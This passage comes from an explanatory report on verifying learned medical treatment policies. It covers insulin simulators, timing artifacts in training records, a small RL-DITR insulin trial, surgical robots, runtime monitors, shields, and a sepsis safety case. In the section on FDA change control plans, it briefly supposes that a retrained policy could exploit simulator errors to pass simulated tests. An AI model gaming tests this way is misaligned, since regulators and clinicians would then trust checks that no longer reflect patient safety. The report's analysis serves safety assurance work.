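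The 2008 version was also weak at low glucose levels, where errors are most dangerous. When glucose falls below a certain level, insulin becomes more effective at lowering it further. The 2008 version left this out, so it could underestimate how far glucose would fall. It also left out glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release more glucose when levels are low, so it could underestimate the recovery. These errors act in opposite directions, and nobody could tell from the simulator alone which was larger for a given patient. The 2013 version added both effects.

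Both versions of the simulator kept each patient's parameters constant, so the same meal and dose, from the same starting state, produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In real patients, insulin often works less well in the morning. Dalla Man and colleagues point out that the FDA accepted both versions for a single meal only, and that simulations of several meals "would not be realistic".

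Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, added changes in insulin sensitivity within the day to the simulator. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller for an artificial pancreas*, a later paper, also varies sensitivity from day to day. Its simulator multiplies each patient's usual sensitivity by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and about 95% of these factors lie between 0.6 and 1.4.

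Variation of this size can turn a correct dose into a dangerous one. If one unit of insulin normally lowers a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, a policy might give three units to bring it from 11 mmol/L down to 5. But if the patient's sensitivity is 40% higher that day, the same dose lowers glucose by 8.4 mmol/L and leaves it at 2.6, which is dangerously low. A simulator with constant sensitivity would not reveal this danger.

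Better simulation has largely closed this gap, but only because researchers first measured the variation in people. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists other weaknesses in the newer simulator, including rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein in meals.

Improvements to the simulator also take a long time to reach the studies that need them. Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*, used a commercial version without daily changes in insulin sensitivity. They knew this could limit the value of simulations with several meals, but didn't want to alter a model that the FDA had approved. Official acceptance can keep an outdated model in use. Many studies of learned policies use Simglucose, a free program whose documentation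 describes it as a copy of the 2008 version.

### When the next decision comes

Even a perfect virtual patient can give misleading results if the policy acts on a different schedule in the hospital. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied this problem with insulin infusions in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Hospital staff measure glucose and change doses at irregular times, but most learning algorithms require regular steps, so researchers often divide the records into equal blocks, such as four hours, and average the data in each. Of 50 studies that trained treatment policies on health records, 43 used data converted to regular intervals.

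Averaging data over blocks of time can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose level of 14 mmol/L at 10:20 and increases the insulin at 10:34. A common method pairs the treatment in each block with the measurements from the block before, to avoid using information from the future. With one-hour blocks, the 10:34 increase is paired with readings from before 10:00. The reading of 14 then appears to follow the increase, as if the insulin had raised the patient's glucose.

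Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients and found them in more than 70% of cases. Wider time blocks produced more reversals. When staff increased insulin after a high reading, the median delay was 14 minutes. If the reading comes at a random moment, an increase 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour block 77% of the time and the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Averaging also hid dangerous values. For example, readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average to a harmless 6.

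To test how this affects a policy, the group ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from a modified version of Simglucose. They used 18 for training, six for choosing when to stop training and six for the final test, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children in each set. A policy of moderate quality, trained in the simulator, stood in for the doctor and generated ten million recorded steps. Each of its decisions applied for a random period of ten minutes to two hours.

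The group made four versions of these records. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and the other two averaged the data over two or four hours. The group trained three algorithms on each version, one to imitate the simulated doctor and two to improve on it. It repeated the training 50 times for each combination and tested the learned policies on the six unseen patients, with irregular timing.

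Both improving algorithms clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when trained on records with the original timing. All three algorithms did worse than the doctor when trained on four-hour averages, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Among policies trained on altered records, only those from one algorithm with ten-minute steps did better than the doctor, and only modestly.

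The ten-minute version shows why the time between decisions affects safety. A policy trained on it learns to choose doses under the assumption that it can correct them ten minutes later. At the highest rate the study allowed, 0.5 units per minute, the patient receives 5 units in those ten minutes. If the next decision comes only after two hours, the patient receives 60 units, which is more than the 47 units that the average virtual adult in the 2009 paper needs in a whole day.

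The worst outcomes, runs that ended early because glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3, followed a slightly different pattern from the average scores. These limits are extreme, since a patient is in serious danger long before glucose falls to 0.6 mmol/L. After training on averaged data, nearly every run of the imitating algorithm ended early. For the other two algorithms, averaged data also tended to produce the most early endings, but the ten-minute version produced the fewest. Only the original timing reliably improved both the time in the target range and the number of early endings.

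Standard checks on old data did not reveal the problem. Frost and colleagues used the records to estimate how well new policies would do. For policies trained on averaged data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual results because they relied on the same distorted records. A hospital could start a trial based on such an estimate. Four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research, including the model discussed earlier, but the group didn't test how much they distort results in sepsis data.

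The study's published error margins cover differences between training runs, not between patients, and there were only six test patients. The time to the next decision was random, whereas a real nurse responds faster when a patient gets worse. If the modified simulator kept the constant sensitivity of the 2008 version, the 48-hour runs with several meals also go beyond what the FDA accepted. The comparison between the four training sets is still fair because all the policies faced the same simulated patients.

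Developers can fix most of this timing problem without a trial by keeping the original times in the records and testing with realistic delays. But hospital records only cover when staff acted under the old system, so developers need to observe staff on a ward to learn how quickly they will respond to a new policy's advice.

### From virtual patients to sixteen real ones

Learned controllers for type 1 diabetes do very well in simulation. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to set the insulin pump from the past hour of glucose readings, without meal information, and a separate safety module that then adjusts the dose. In the Simglucose simulator, virtual patients spent a median of 87.45% of the time in the target glucose range, with no severe low glucose. *A Hybrid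 Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines a learned policy with a conventional controller and tests the combination on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children from Simglucose. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues note that the approved commercial devices they describe use conventional control methods.

Trials on patients are scarce. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a trial on patients and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied only on old records.

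Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a learned policy on patients in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. They trained it on the records of 12,981 patients. One network, the patient model, learned to predict glucose, and another learned to choose doses by trying them on the patient model. The second network also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within their usual range.

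The patient model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, and by 2.28 at a hospital that had supplied no training data. If the model predicts 6.0 and the true value is 2.13 lower, the patient is at the lower limit of the target range. So even a proof that a policy avoids low glucose in this model would be weak evidence that it does so in patients.

Before the trial, the group compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past cases. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. In a second comparison, a panel that didn't know which plan came from the system preferred the system's plan about 65% of the time. No patient received these doses, so the results show only that experts would approve of them.

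In the trial, 16 patients received insulin on the system's advice for five days, with doctors free to reject it.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-prick tests, mmol/L | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose control improved considerably without more time at low levels, but the trial had no control group. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and five days of regular meals and attentive doctors would probably have helped them anyway. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, which by the zero-failure rule shows only that the risk over five days is below about 17%, at 95% confidence.

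The final 85.5% is not comparable to the 87.45% from simulation, though the figures are close, because the simulated patients had type 1 diabetes and used a pump that adjusted itself, while the real ones had type 2 diabetes, took injections, ate hospital food and had a doctor approve each dose. A direct comparison would have to test the same policy in the simulator and then on the kind of patients the simulator represents.

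The trial also provides little evidence about patients outside this setting. It took place at one of the hospitals that had supplied the training data. The patients in those data had no acute illness or surgery, and 92% were Han Chinese. Wang, Liu and colleagues name differences in diet and exercise outside hospital as an open problem and call for a large randomized trial at several hospitals. Such a trial could measure how much of the improvement came from the system, which neither a better patient model nor more expert reviews could do.

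### Surgery outside the simulator

Simulating surgery is harder in some ways than simulating glucose. An insulin policy works from a few numbers that a sensor can measure, whereas a surgical instrument changes the shape of whatever it touches. Surgery also has no equivalent of the UVA/Padova simulator, which dozens of groups have used and compared with human data. An earlier policy from the retraction study's research group failed in most attempts when moved from simulation to a synthetic kidney.

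Learning from real tissue avoids part of this problem. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of people clipping and cutting the duct and artery, which is one part of a gallbladder removal. One network converts camera images into instructions in ordinary language, such as which clip to place next or how to correct a mistake, and another turns each instruction into movement. The robot completed this part of the operation without a person taking over on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in the training recordings.

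This is much stronger evidence of skill than a run in a simulator, but eight successes in eight attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs also came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The networks process whole camera images with transformers, which current verifiers can hardly analyse. The retraction policy is easy to verify because it has just eight inputs, but it has only worked in simulation.

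The next table lists the main differences between simulated and real operations, and the kind of test that could address each.

| Difference | What can go wrong | What simulation and bench tests can settle | What remains for operations on living animals or patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue | Fat tears, slips out of the gripper or stretches further than expected | Bench tests on animal tissue can measure grip and stretch, and the simulator can then vary both | Scarred or inflamed tissue, which differs from patient to patient |
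| Bleeding | Blood hides the target, and stopping it becomes more urgent than the task | A pump can push fluid through an organ on the bench to imitate a leak | How badly the policy's own mistakes bleed, and whether a surgeon can take over in time |
| Smoke | Instruments that cut with heat fill the view with smoke | Almost everything, because smoke in a closed box blurs the image in much the same way | Confirmation only |
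| Camera error | The policy receives a wrong position for the tip or the target | The robot can touch points at known positions, which gives the error directly | Errors that develop during a long operation, for example from a dirty lens |
| Anatomy that differs from the scan | The marked boundary no longer matches the bone or vessel | A simulator can show how large a shift the policy tolerates | How large the shifts are in practice |

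Researchers can measure the shifts in anatomy while a surgeon operates as usual and the system only records where the organs are and what the policy would have done. This puts no patient at risk from the policy, but the recordings can't show how the tissue would have responded to the policy's moves.

The position errors also add up. Suppose the camera is accurate to within 1 mm, the match between scan and patient is accurate to within 2 mm, and breathing moves the organ by up to 3 mm. In the worst case, a boundary on the scan is 6 mm from its true position. A closed-loop proof can allow for this by requiring the tip to stay at least 6 mm from every forbidden area. But if the only way to the tumour is a gap 10 mm wide with bone on both sides, the margins overlap and no safe path is left. The team would have to reduce the errors themselves, for instance with a better camera or by tracking the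 organ during the operation, because a better simulator wouldn't change them.

### Doctors as part of the system

A proof about a policy assumes that the policy's decisions reach the patient unchanged. In the diabetes trial, doctors followed 90.2% of the recommendations, so the good results came from both the system and the doctors. The policy would be more dangerous without the doctors if they mostly rejected harmful doses, but it might be safer without them if they mostly rejected good ones.

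How doctors respond to a policy's advice can greatly change how much harm results. Suppose that 1% of a policy's recommendations are dangerous and that doctors catch 90% of these. One recommendation in 1,000 then does harm. If months of good advice make the doctors less careful and they catch only half, the same policy does harm five times in 1,000. Doctors can also cause harm by overriding good advice. If they replace 10% of the recommendations with their own doses and 2% of those doses are harmful, that adds two harmful doses per 1,000 recommendations.

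In a study with 20 patients, Wang, Liu and colleagues had specialists review the system's advice twice, at least two weeks apart. The specialists adopted 77.5% of it at the second review, considerably more than at the first, which the group interprets as growing trust. That trust may have been justified, but the increase in adoption can't show that it was, because doctors who have stopped checking the advice also adopt more of it. The 14 doctors who filled in a questionnaire after the later trial rated the system's safety at 4.29 out of 5, which also measures their confidence.

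Overrides also change the situations in which the policy is used. When a doctor halves a dose, the patient's glucose may reach a level that the policy's own dose would not have produced, and the policy's next recommendation may lie outside the region that a verifier checked. A closed-loop proof can account for overrides by letting the doctor choose any dose within certain limits at any step. Such a proof is harder to complete, and someone still has to set those limits.

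A hospital can measure some of this behaviour before any patient is involved by giving doctors realistic cases, inserting a few dangerous recommendations and counting how many they catch. But doctors in an exercise know that someone is watching and have no other patients to look after. Only a long trial or monitoring during actual use can show how carefully they check the 500th recommendation on a night shift.

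### What regulators ask for

The FDA judges a simulation by the decision it supports. In its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the agency asks the manufacturer to state the question the model helps answer, the model's role in answering it, and the risk involved. The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the manufacturer needs that the model is accurate for this purpose.

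The insulin simulator illustrates the principle, although it was accepted long before the guidance. The decision in April 2008 was whether to begin a small human trial. It relied heavily on the simulator, but medical staff could watch each patient and give glucose if levels fell too far. A decision to let a company sell a pump controller for home use on the same evidence would rely on the simulator just as heavily, and a mistake at night could kill someone. The simulator could therefore be good enough for the first decision but not for the second.

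For the retraction policy, the manufacturer would have to compare the simulated fat with real tissue on whatever the safety claim depends on. A claim that the instrument never touches the spine depends mainly on the positions of the tip and the bone, while a claim that the fat doesn't tear also depends on the forces. Realistic images would not be enough to support either claim.

The guidance covers models built from physical or physiological principles and excludes those that only learn patterns from data. It therefore covers the equations of the UVA/Padova simulator, but not the patient model in RL-DITR or the Markov chain for sepsis, so a manufacturer would have to justify those two in another way.

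A simulator's design can also make it suitable for one purpose and useless for another. Liventsev and colleagues describe Virtu-ALS, which trains students in emergency care. If a student's decision violates the standard protocol, the program records a mistake and doesn't carry out the decision. This works well for teaching, but a policy that performs perfectly in Virtu-ALS has only learned to follow the protocol. The simulator can't show whether a different treatment would have helped or harmed the patient.

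Manufacturers often want to retrain learned policies. In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI-based device in its original application, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A formal safety property would fit well into such a plan, because a verifier can apply the same check to every version. An insulin policy might have to satisfy a fixed set of properties and then complete a fixed number of simulated days. But a retrained policy may get better scores by exploiting an error in the simulator, and it would then pass the simulated test every time. The earlier human trial wouldn't rule this out, because its patients received doses from a different version. The plan would need to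 state how large a change in the doses requires new evidence from patients.

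## Can the remaining assumptions be checked instead of trusted?

A device can check some of the remaining assumptions while it runs, and a hospital can collect evidence for others. Neither can prove that a guarantee about a model also holds for a patient, and critics of program verification have argued since the 1980s that no method can prove this.

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies a specification, but engineers write both from the same model of the world, so if the model leaves out the moon, the specification does too. Smith would rather call what the proof shows "relative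 consistency" than correctness.

Smith also mentions a program that administers drugs, which needs a model of how fast a patient absorbs them. The rate might be proportional to weight or to body surface area. A 20 kg child has about 29% of a 70 kg adult's weight but about 44% of the surface area, so the two models can lead to doses that differ, with one about 50% larger than the other. With either model, a verifier could prove that the pump delivers the dose calculated from it. Simulating treatment would not show which model is right, because the simulator would also contain one of the two.

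The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but that a running program is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is never certain. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He was disputing a claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it in a given environment. The article drew angry letters, including *Editorial Process Verification*, which objected that verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee.

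Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted the gap between model and world but not Fetzer's conclusion that proofs have little to offer. All applied mathematics has this gap. A theorem about a model applies to the world if the model fits, which is again the conditional form (A₁ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ P. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but experience can give good reasons to believe it does.

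Barwise seems to be right, since Fetzer's argument would also rule out calculating the load on a bridge. But some assumptions deserve much more trust than others. People design computers and understand them well, so models of hardware are usually reliable. Barwise considers users and surroundings far harder to model, and notes that many faults in released software come from situations or uses that nobody anticipated. For the retraction policy, the fat and the surgeon are harder to model than the arithmetic of a network with eight inputs.

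### Comparing each movement with the model

A runtime monitor tests an assumption during use. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, built a learning method around two monitors. They start from a theorem of the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

The guarantee is that if the system starts in a permitted state, it will be safe after any number of rounds, each consisting of a control decision followed by physical motion. The control part lists the permitted actions for each state, so a learning algorithm can still look for the most efficient one. The motion part is a set of differential equations.

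Once a theorem prover has checked this statement, another program derives two formulas from it. The controller monitor, CM(s, a), is true if action a is permitted in state s. The model monitor, MM(s, a, s′), is true if the equations allow action a to take the system from s to s′. At every step, the computer first applies the model monitor to the movement that has just happened. If the movement fits the equations, the policy may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

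Fulton and Platzer prove that a system controlled this way never leaves the safe states, even while learning, provided the model is accurate. The proof relies on a condition, similar to a barrier function, that no permitted action can break.

In the rib example, the arm can advance 0.5 mm, hold still or retreat 0.5 mm in each step, and the model assumes that the rib moves at most 0.2 mm closer. Under that assumption, advancing is safe when the gap is more than 0.7 mm, holding still is safe above 0.2 mm, and retreating is always safe. Suppose the rib actually moves 0.3 mm closer per step. An advance from 1.1 mm then leaves a gap of 0.3 mm. The gap has shrunk by 0.8 mm, more than the 0.7 mm the model allows, so the model monitor detects the error and the arm can retreat, gaining 0.2 mm per step. Without the monitor, the policy could hold still, which the proof permits at 0.3 mm, and the rib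 would touch the arm on its next movement.

But if the advance starts from 0.8 mm, the tip touches bone in the same step that reveals the error, because a monitor can detect an error only after it has happened. Even if one movement fits the model, the next may not, for instance if the patient coughs.

The retreat in this example is an addition to the published algorithm. After the model fails, the published version lets the policy try any action. Fulton and Platzer call this behavior speculation, and no theorem covers it. It may be acceptable for a simulated car, but a hospital would want a fixed response.

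The experiment used a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After training, the policy was run from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In a second version, the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of jumping by two units, which was impossible under the model. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Simulated road | Training | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
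|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As in the model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With random jumps | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With random jumps | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored policy never crashed, as the theorem predicts, but it lost the car ahead in 96% of cases, which made it nearly useless. According to the paper's text, monitoring made this less common, but the paper's own figures put it at more than five times the ordinary policy's rate. The ordinary policy crashed in 82% of cases, so it had learned very little, and the comparison doesn't show how monitoring would affect a well-trained policy.

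The five crashes with random jumps are an encouraging result, but the theorem does not cover it. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the policy for returning to states that fit the model. When the probability of a jump was 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In these experiments, the computer receives the exact state of both cars. The paper's example model monitor requires position and speed to match the equations exactly. With noisy readings from real sensors, it would raise an alarm at almost every step. A usable monitor needs a tolerance, but if the tolerance is wide, the monitor will miss small errors in the model, so the proof has to allow for those errors in advance.

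### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield doesn't require a theorem about the policy either. It uses a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe and blocks the others. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to a policy. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

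To compute a shield with an absolute guarantee, a program works backwards from harm, as in reachability analysis, and treats the environment as an opponent. It marks the harmful states and every state from which the environment can force harm, whatever the policy does. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. In the rib example, the arm can always avoid contact by retreating, so the program marks only contact itself. The shield therefore allows the same actions as before, such as advancing from more than 0.7 mm away.

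If the rib can move 0.6 mm per step, the gap shrinks even when the arm retreats. The program eventually marks every gap as unsafe, so no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in this case, if possible. In surgery, that might mean allowing light contact with bone, which a surgeon would have to approve.

The model behind a shield can be much smaller than a full simulator, because it can leave out details irrelevant to safety. Existing methods can handle models with billions of states. The shield doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it stays valid when developers retrain the policy. But its guarantee holds only relative to its model. The shield cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle, and it offers no protection from dangers the model omits. The surgical safety controller described earlier, which worked like a shield, still allowed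 48 collisions in simulation.

Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield can use probabilities. It allows an action if the policy could still keep the total risk over the next few steps within a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Because the shield repeats this calculation at each step without counting earlier risks, the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose that at each of four steps a policy can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk of disaster, and that the limit is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because three harmless ones could follow, and it allows the risky action at each later step by the same calculation. A policy that takes it every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues point out this weakness themselves. A shield could instead count the risks already taken, but this is harder to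 compute and can block actions because of dangers that the system has already escaped.

A complete ban on risk can also make a policy less efficient. In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivers packages between buildings in wind. With a shield that allowed no risk, it learned to take a long detour. With a shield that allowed up to a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps, it found a shorter route and learned faster than it did without a shield.

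### When stopping is not safe

Monitors and shields must both detect danger early enough to act on it. If the tip approaches bone at 5 mm per second and image processing takes 0.2 seconds, the tip is 1 mm closer by the time the computer can react. If the policy and the monitor use the same camera, a wrong position estimate can cause errors in both.

Judging from images whether a gripper holds the fat is harder than measuring a gap in millimetres. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 detectors that judge the outcomes of robot manipulation using vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes it identified correctly. If both shares were 77% and one grasp in 100 failed, the detector would miss nearly a quarter of the failures.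 About 29 of every 30 alarms would be false, so staff would soon start to ignore it.

Even a correct alarm helps only if there is something safe to do next. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking for a car and landing for a drone. In the rib example, stopping is wrong because the rib keeps moving. A retraction arm that lets go of the fat may drop it onto another instrument.

Stopping a drug can be more harmful than continuing it, so a monitor that switched off a vasopressor pump whenever the patient's response didn't fit the model could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) lists very low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure and heart attack among the possible effects of a sharp drop in vasopressor dose. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, with a half-life of seconds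 or minutes. If the half-life is two minutes, only about 3% of the drug is left ten minutes after the pump stops.

Keeping the last dose and calling a doctor is a better fallback, but only for a while. Someone has to establish how long a patient can safely stay on an unchanged dose and how quickly a doctor arrives at night, because neither the policy nor its verifier provides this information.

### A safety case for sepsis treatment

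A safety case combines this kind of evidence into one argument. England's National Health Service requires one for its health IT systems. Jia and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and an intensive-care doctor, built one for a learned policy that recommends fluids and vasopressors.

The researchers first described how a hospital would use the policy. A doctor chooses a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Nurses then give the drug. Researchers can compare the doctor's first and final doses to see how strongly the policy influences doctors.

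Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through this process, asking at each step what would happen if something was missing, unnecessary, late or wrong. For vasopressors, they found six hazards, such as a delay or the wrong drug. They examined one hazard in detail, a sudden change between two consecutive doses, and listed 19 possible causes. These include a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error and a doctor who trusts the policy too readily. Five of the causes lie in the policy's design and training.

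They used these causes to derive requirements for the policy. The main one was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and tested an existing policy on the records of 2,160 patients. The policy recommended at least one such change for 35% of them, whereas doctors had made one for 3%. After the group gave the policy the relative change in dose as an additional input and penalised large jumps during training, its share fell to 8%.

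The finished argument is a tree whose top claim is that the risk of the treatment is under control. Each claim rests on narrower ones, down to the lowest, which rest on evidence. The table shows where the argument about sudden changes still depends on judgement.

| Claim | Evidence | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important causes | A systematic review by five specialists | Whether they overlooked something |
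| A change above 0.75 is dangerous | Published dosing practice, in which doses above 0.5 count as high | Whether smaller changes are dangerous too |
| The policy rarely recommends such changes | 8% of the test patients | Whether 8% is "close" to the doctors' 3% |
| Doctors will catch the rest | Training, the order of decisions and a ranking of the inputs that influence the policy | How carefully a busy doctor checks |

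Jia and colleagues conclude that 8% satisfies the requirement, although it is almost three times the doctors' rate and they had not set an acceptable rate in advance. The threshold of 0.75 also treats some very similar changes differently. The policy chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the lowest level to the highest counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786, a change of 0.746, doesn't. The test also used records of patients whom doctors had treated, so it can't show how often the policy would recommend sudden changes for patients who had been following its advice.

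The evidence for the policy comes from tests, design choices and the selection of data, but a formal proof would fit into the same tree. If the previous dose is one of the policy's inputs, a verifier could try to prove that the policy never prefers the highest dose when the previous dose was zero. A shield could also block that jump. But doctors made sudden changes for 3% of the patients, and some of those patients may have needed them. If so, a policy proven never to make the jump would sometimes withhold the right treatment. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to decide whether to forbid the jump before an engineer proves that it cannot happen.

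The published case leaves the argument about fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards for later. It would also need revision if the hospital changed the order of decisions. Jia and colleagues suggest that doctors could see the policy's recommendation first once they trust it, but this would remove a safeguard against accepting bad advice.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

The dispute of the 1980s has returned on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. These need three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. A shield for a simulated drone has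 all three on a small scale. Its world model is a grid with wind, its specification is a list of cells to avoid, and its verifier is the program that marks dangerous states.

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can supply the first two parts for the dangers that worry people most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he repeats Smith's point that proofs are about symbols, not the world. He also argues that the relevant physical systems are too complex to model adequately, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions completely enough for a proof.

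The strength of this objection depends on how much the world model has to contain. A proof can use a 0.2 mm limit on the rib's movement without any theory of breathing, because a cautious model only has to include everything that can happen, not predict what will. This works when harm depends on a few measurable quantities with known limits, but it isn't clear that it works for an AI system that answers any question from anyone, where the harm depends on what people do with the answers.

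Medicine lies somewhere between these cases. Smith thought verification was most likely to succeed in areas with a fixed and regular set of objects and relationships, such as warehouse stock, flight paths and bacterial infection of the blood. But even blood infection is a difficult area, because confounding can distort sepsis models however many records they use.

Specifications cause at least as much trouble. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot tasks in which about a quarter of the failures involved a faulty definition of success, which even a perfect verifier would have enforced. The definition either included a condition that the robot's instructions didn't mention or contradicted them.

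*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, recommends defence in depth rather than any single kind of assurance, with separate research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. It treats verification as a subject for further research, not as something developers of general AI systems can already provide.

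### What the incompleteness result rules out

Hasan (2026) concludes in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity, however much computing power it has. This appears to go further than Dickson. If it applied to a single surgical policy, some safe policies might be impossible to verify even in a perfect model.

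The result concerns instances, each made up of an input, the system's output and a set of rules. (Hasan calls the rules a policy, but they are unrelated to a learned policy.) P(x) means that the output in instance x obeys the rules. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can print them without containing nearly all of them.

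Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the proof system could prove, for some x, that no program shorter than one billion bits prints x. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program only has to contain a description of the proof system and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the proven statement.

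The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on anything about safety. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, and adding a second claim to the statement doesn't make it easier to prove. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof of P(x) alone, which is all a safety verifier has to provide. Hasan's conclusion about certifying safe behaviour therefore doesn't follow.

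Suppose the only rule is that the output must be "stay", and the input is an arbitrarily long, random sensor reading. If the output is "stay", a program can prove that the instance obeys the rule by checking that one word, even though it cannot prove how complex the reading is. The same is true of any rule that a program can always check in finite time.

For one fixed policy, a step-wise verifier only has to determine whether f(x) lies outside Y for every x in X. If the network consists of sums and the function max(0, ·), as in the earlier toy example, and linear inequalities define X and Y, there is a method that always gives the right answer. It splits each max(0, ·) into two cases, depending on whether the input is negative, and solves a set of linear inequalities for each combination of cases. The number of combinations can double with each max(0, ·), so the practical limit is time. This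 limit doesn't affect the proofs for the three colonoscopy policies.

Verification also has theoretical limits. If the rules can include any mathematical question, such as whether a given program ever stops, no verifier can answer all of them. Könighofer and colleagues note that some planning problems are undecidable when the system can observe only part of its surroundings, as are most verification problems for several systems acting separately. Undecidable means that no single algorithm solves every problem of that kind, but a proof may still be possible for a particular policy in a particular model.

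Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This helps because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But it would not avoid the limit the paper claims. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof in a given system, so an instance with no proof in that system could not be certified this way either.
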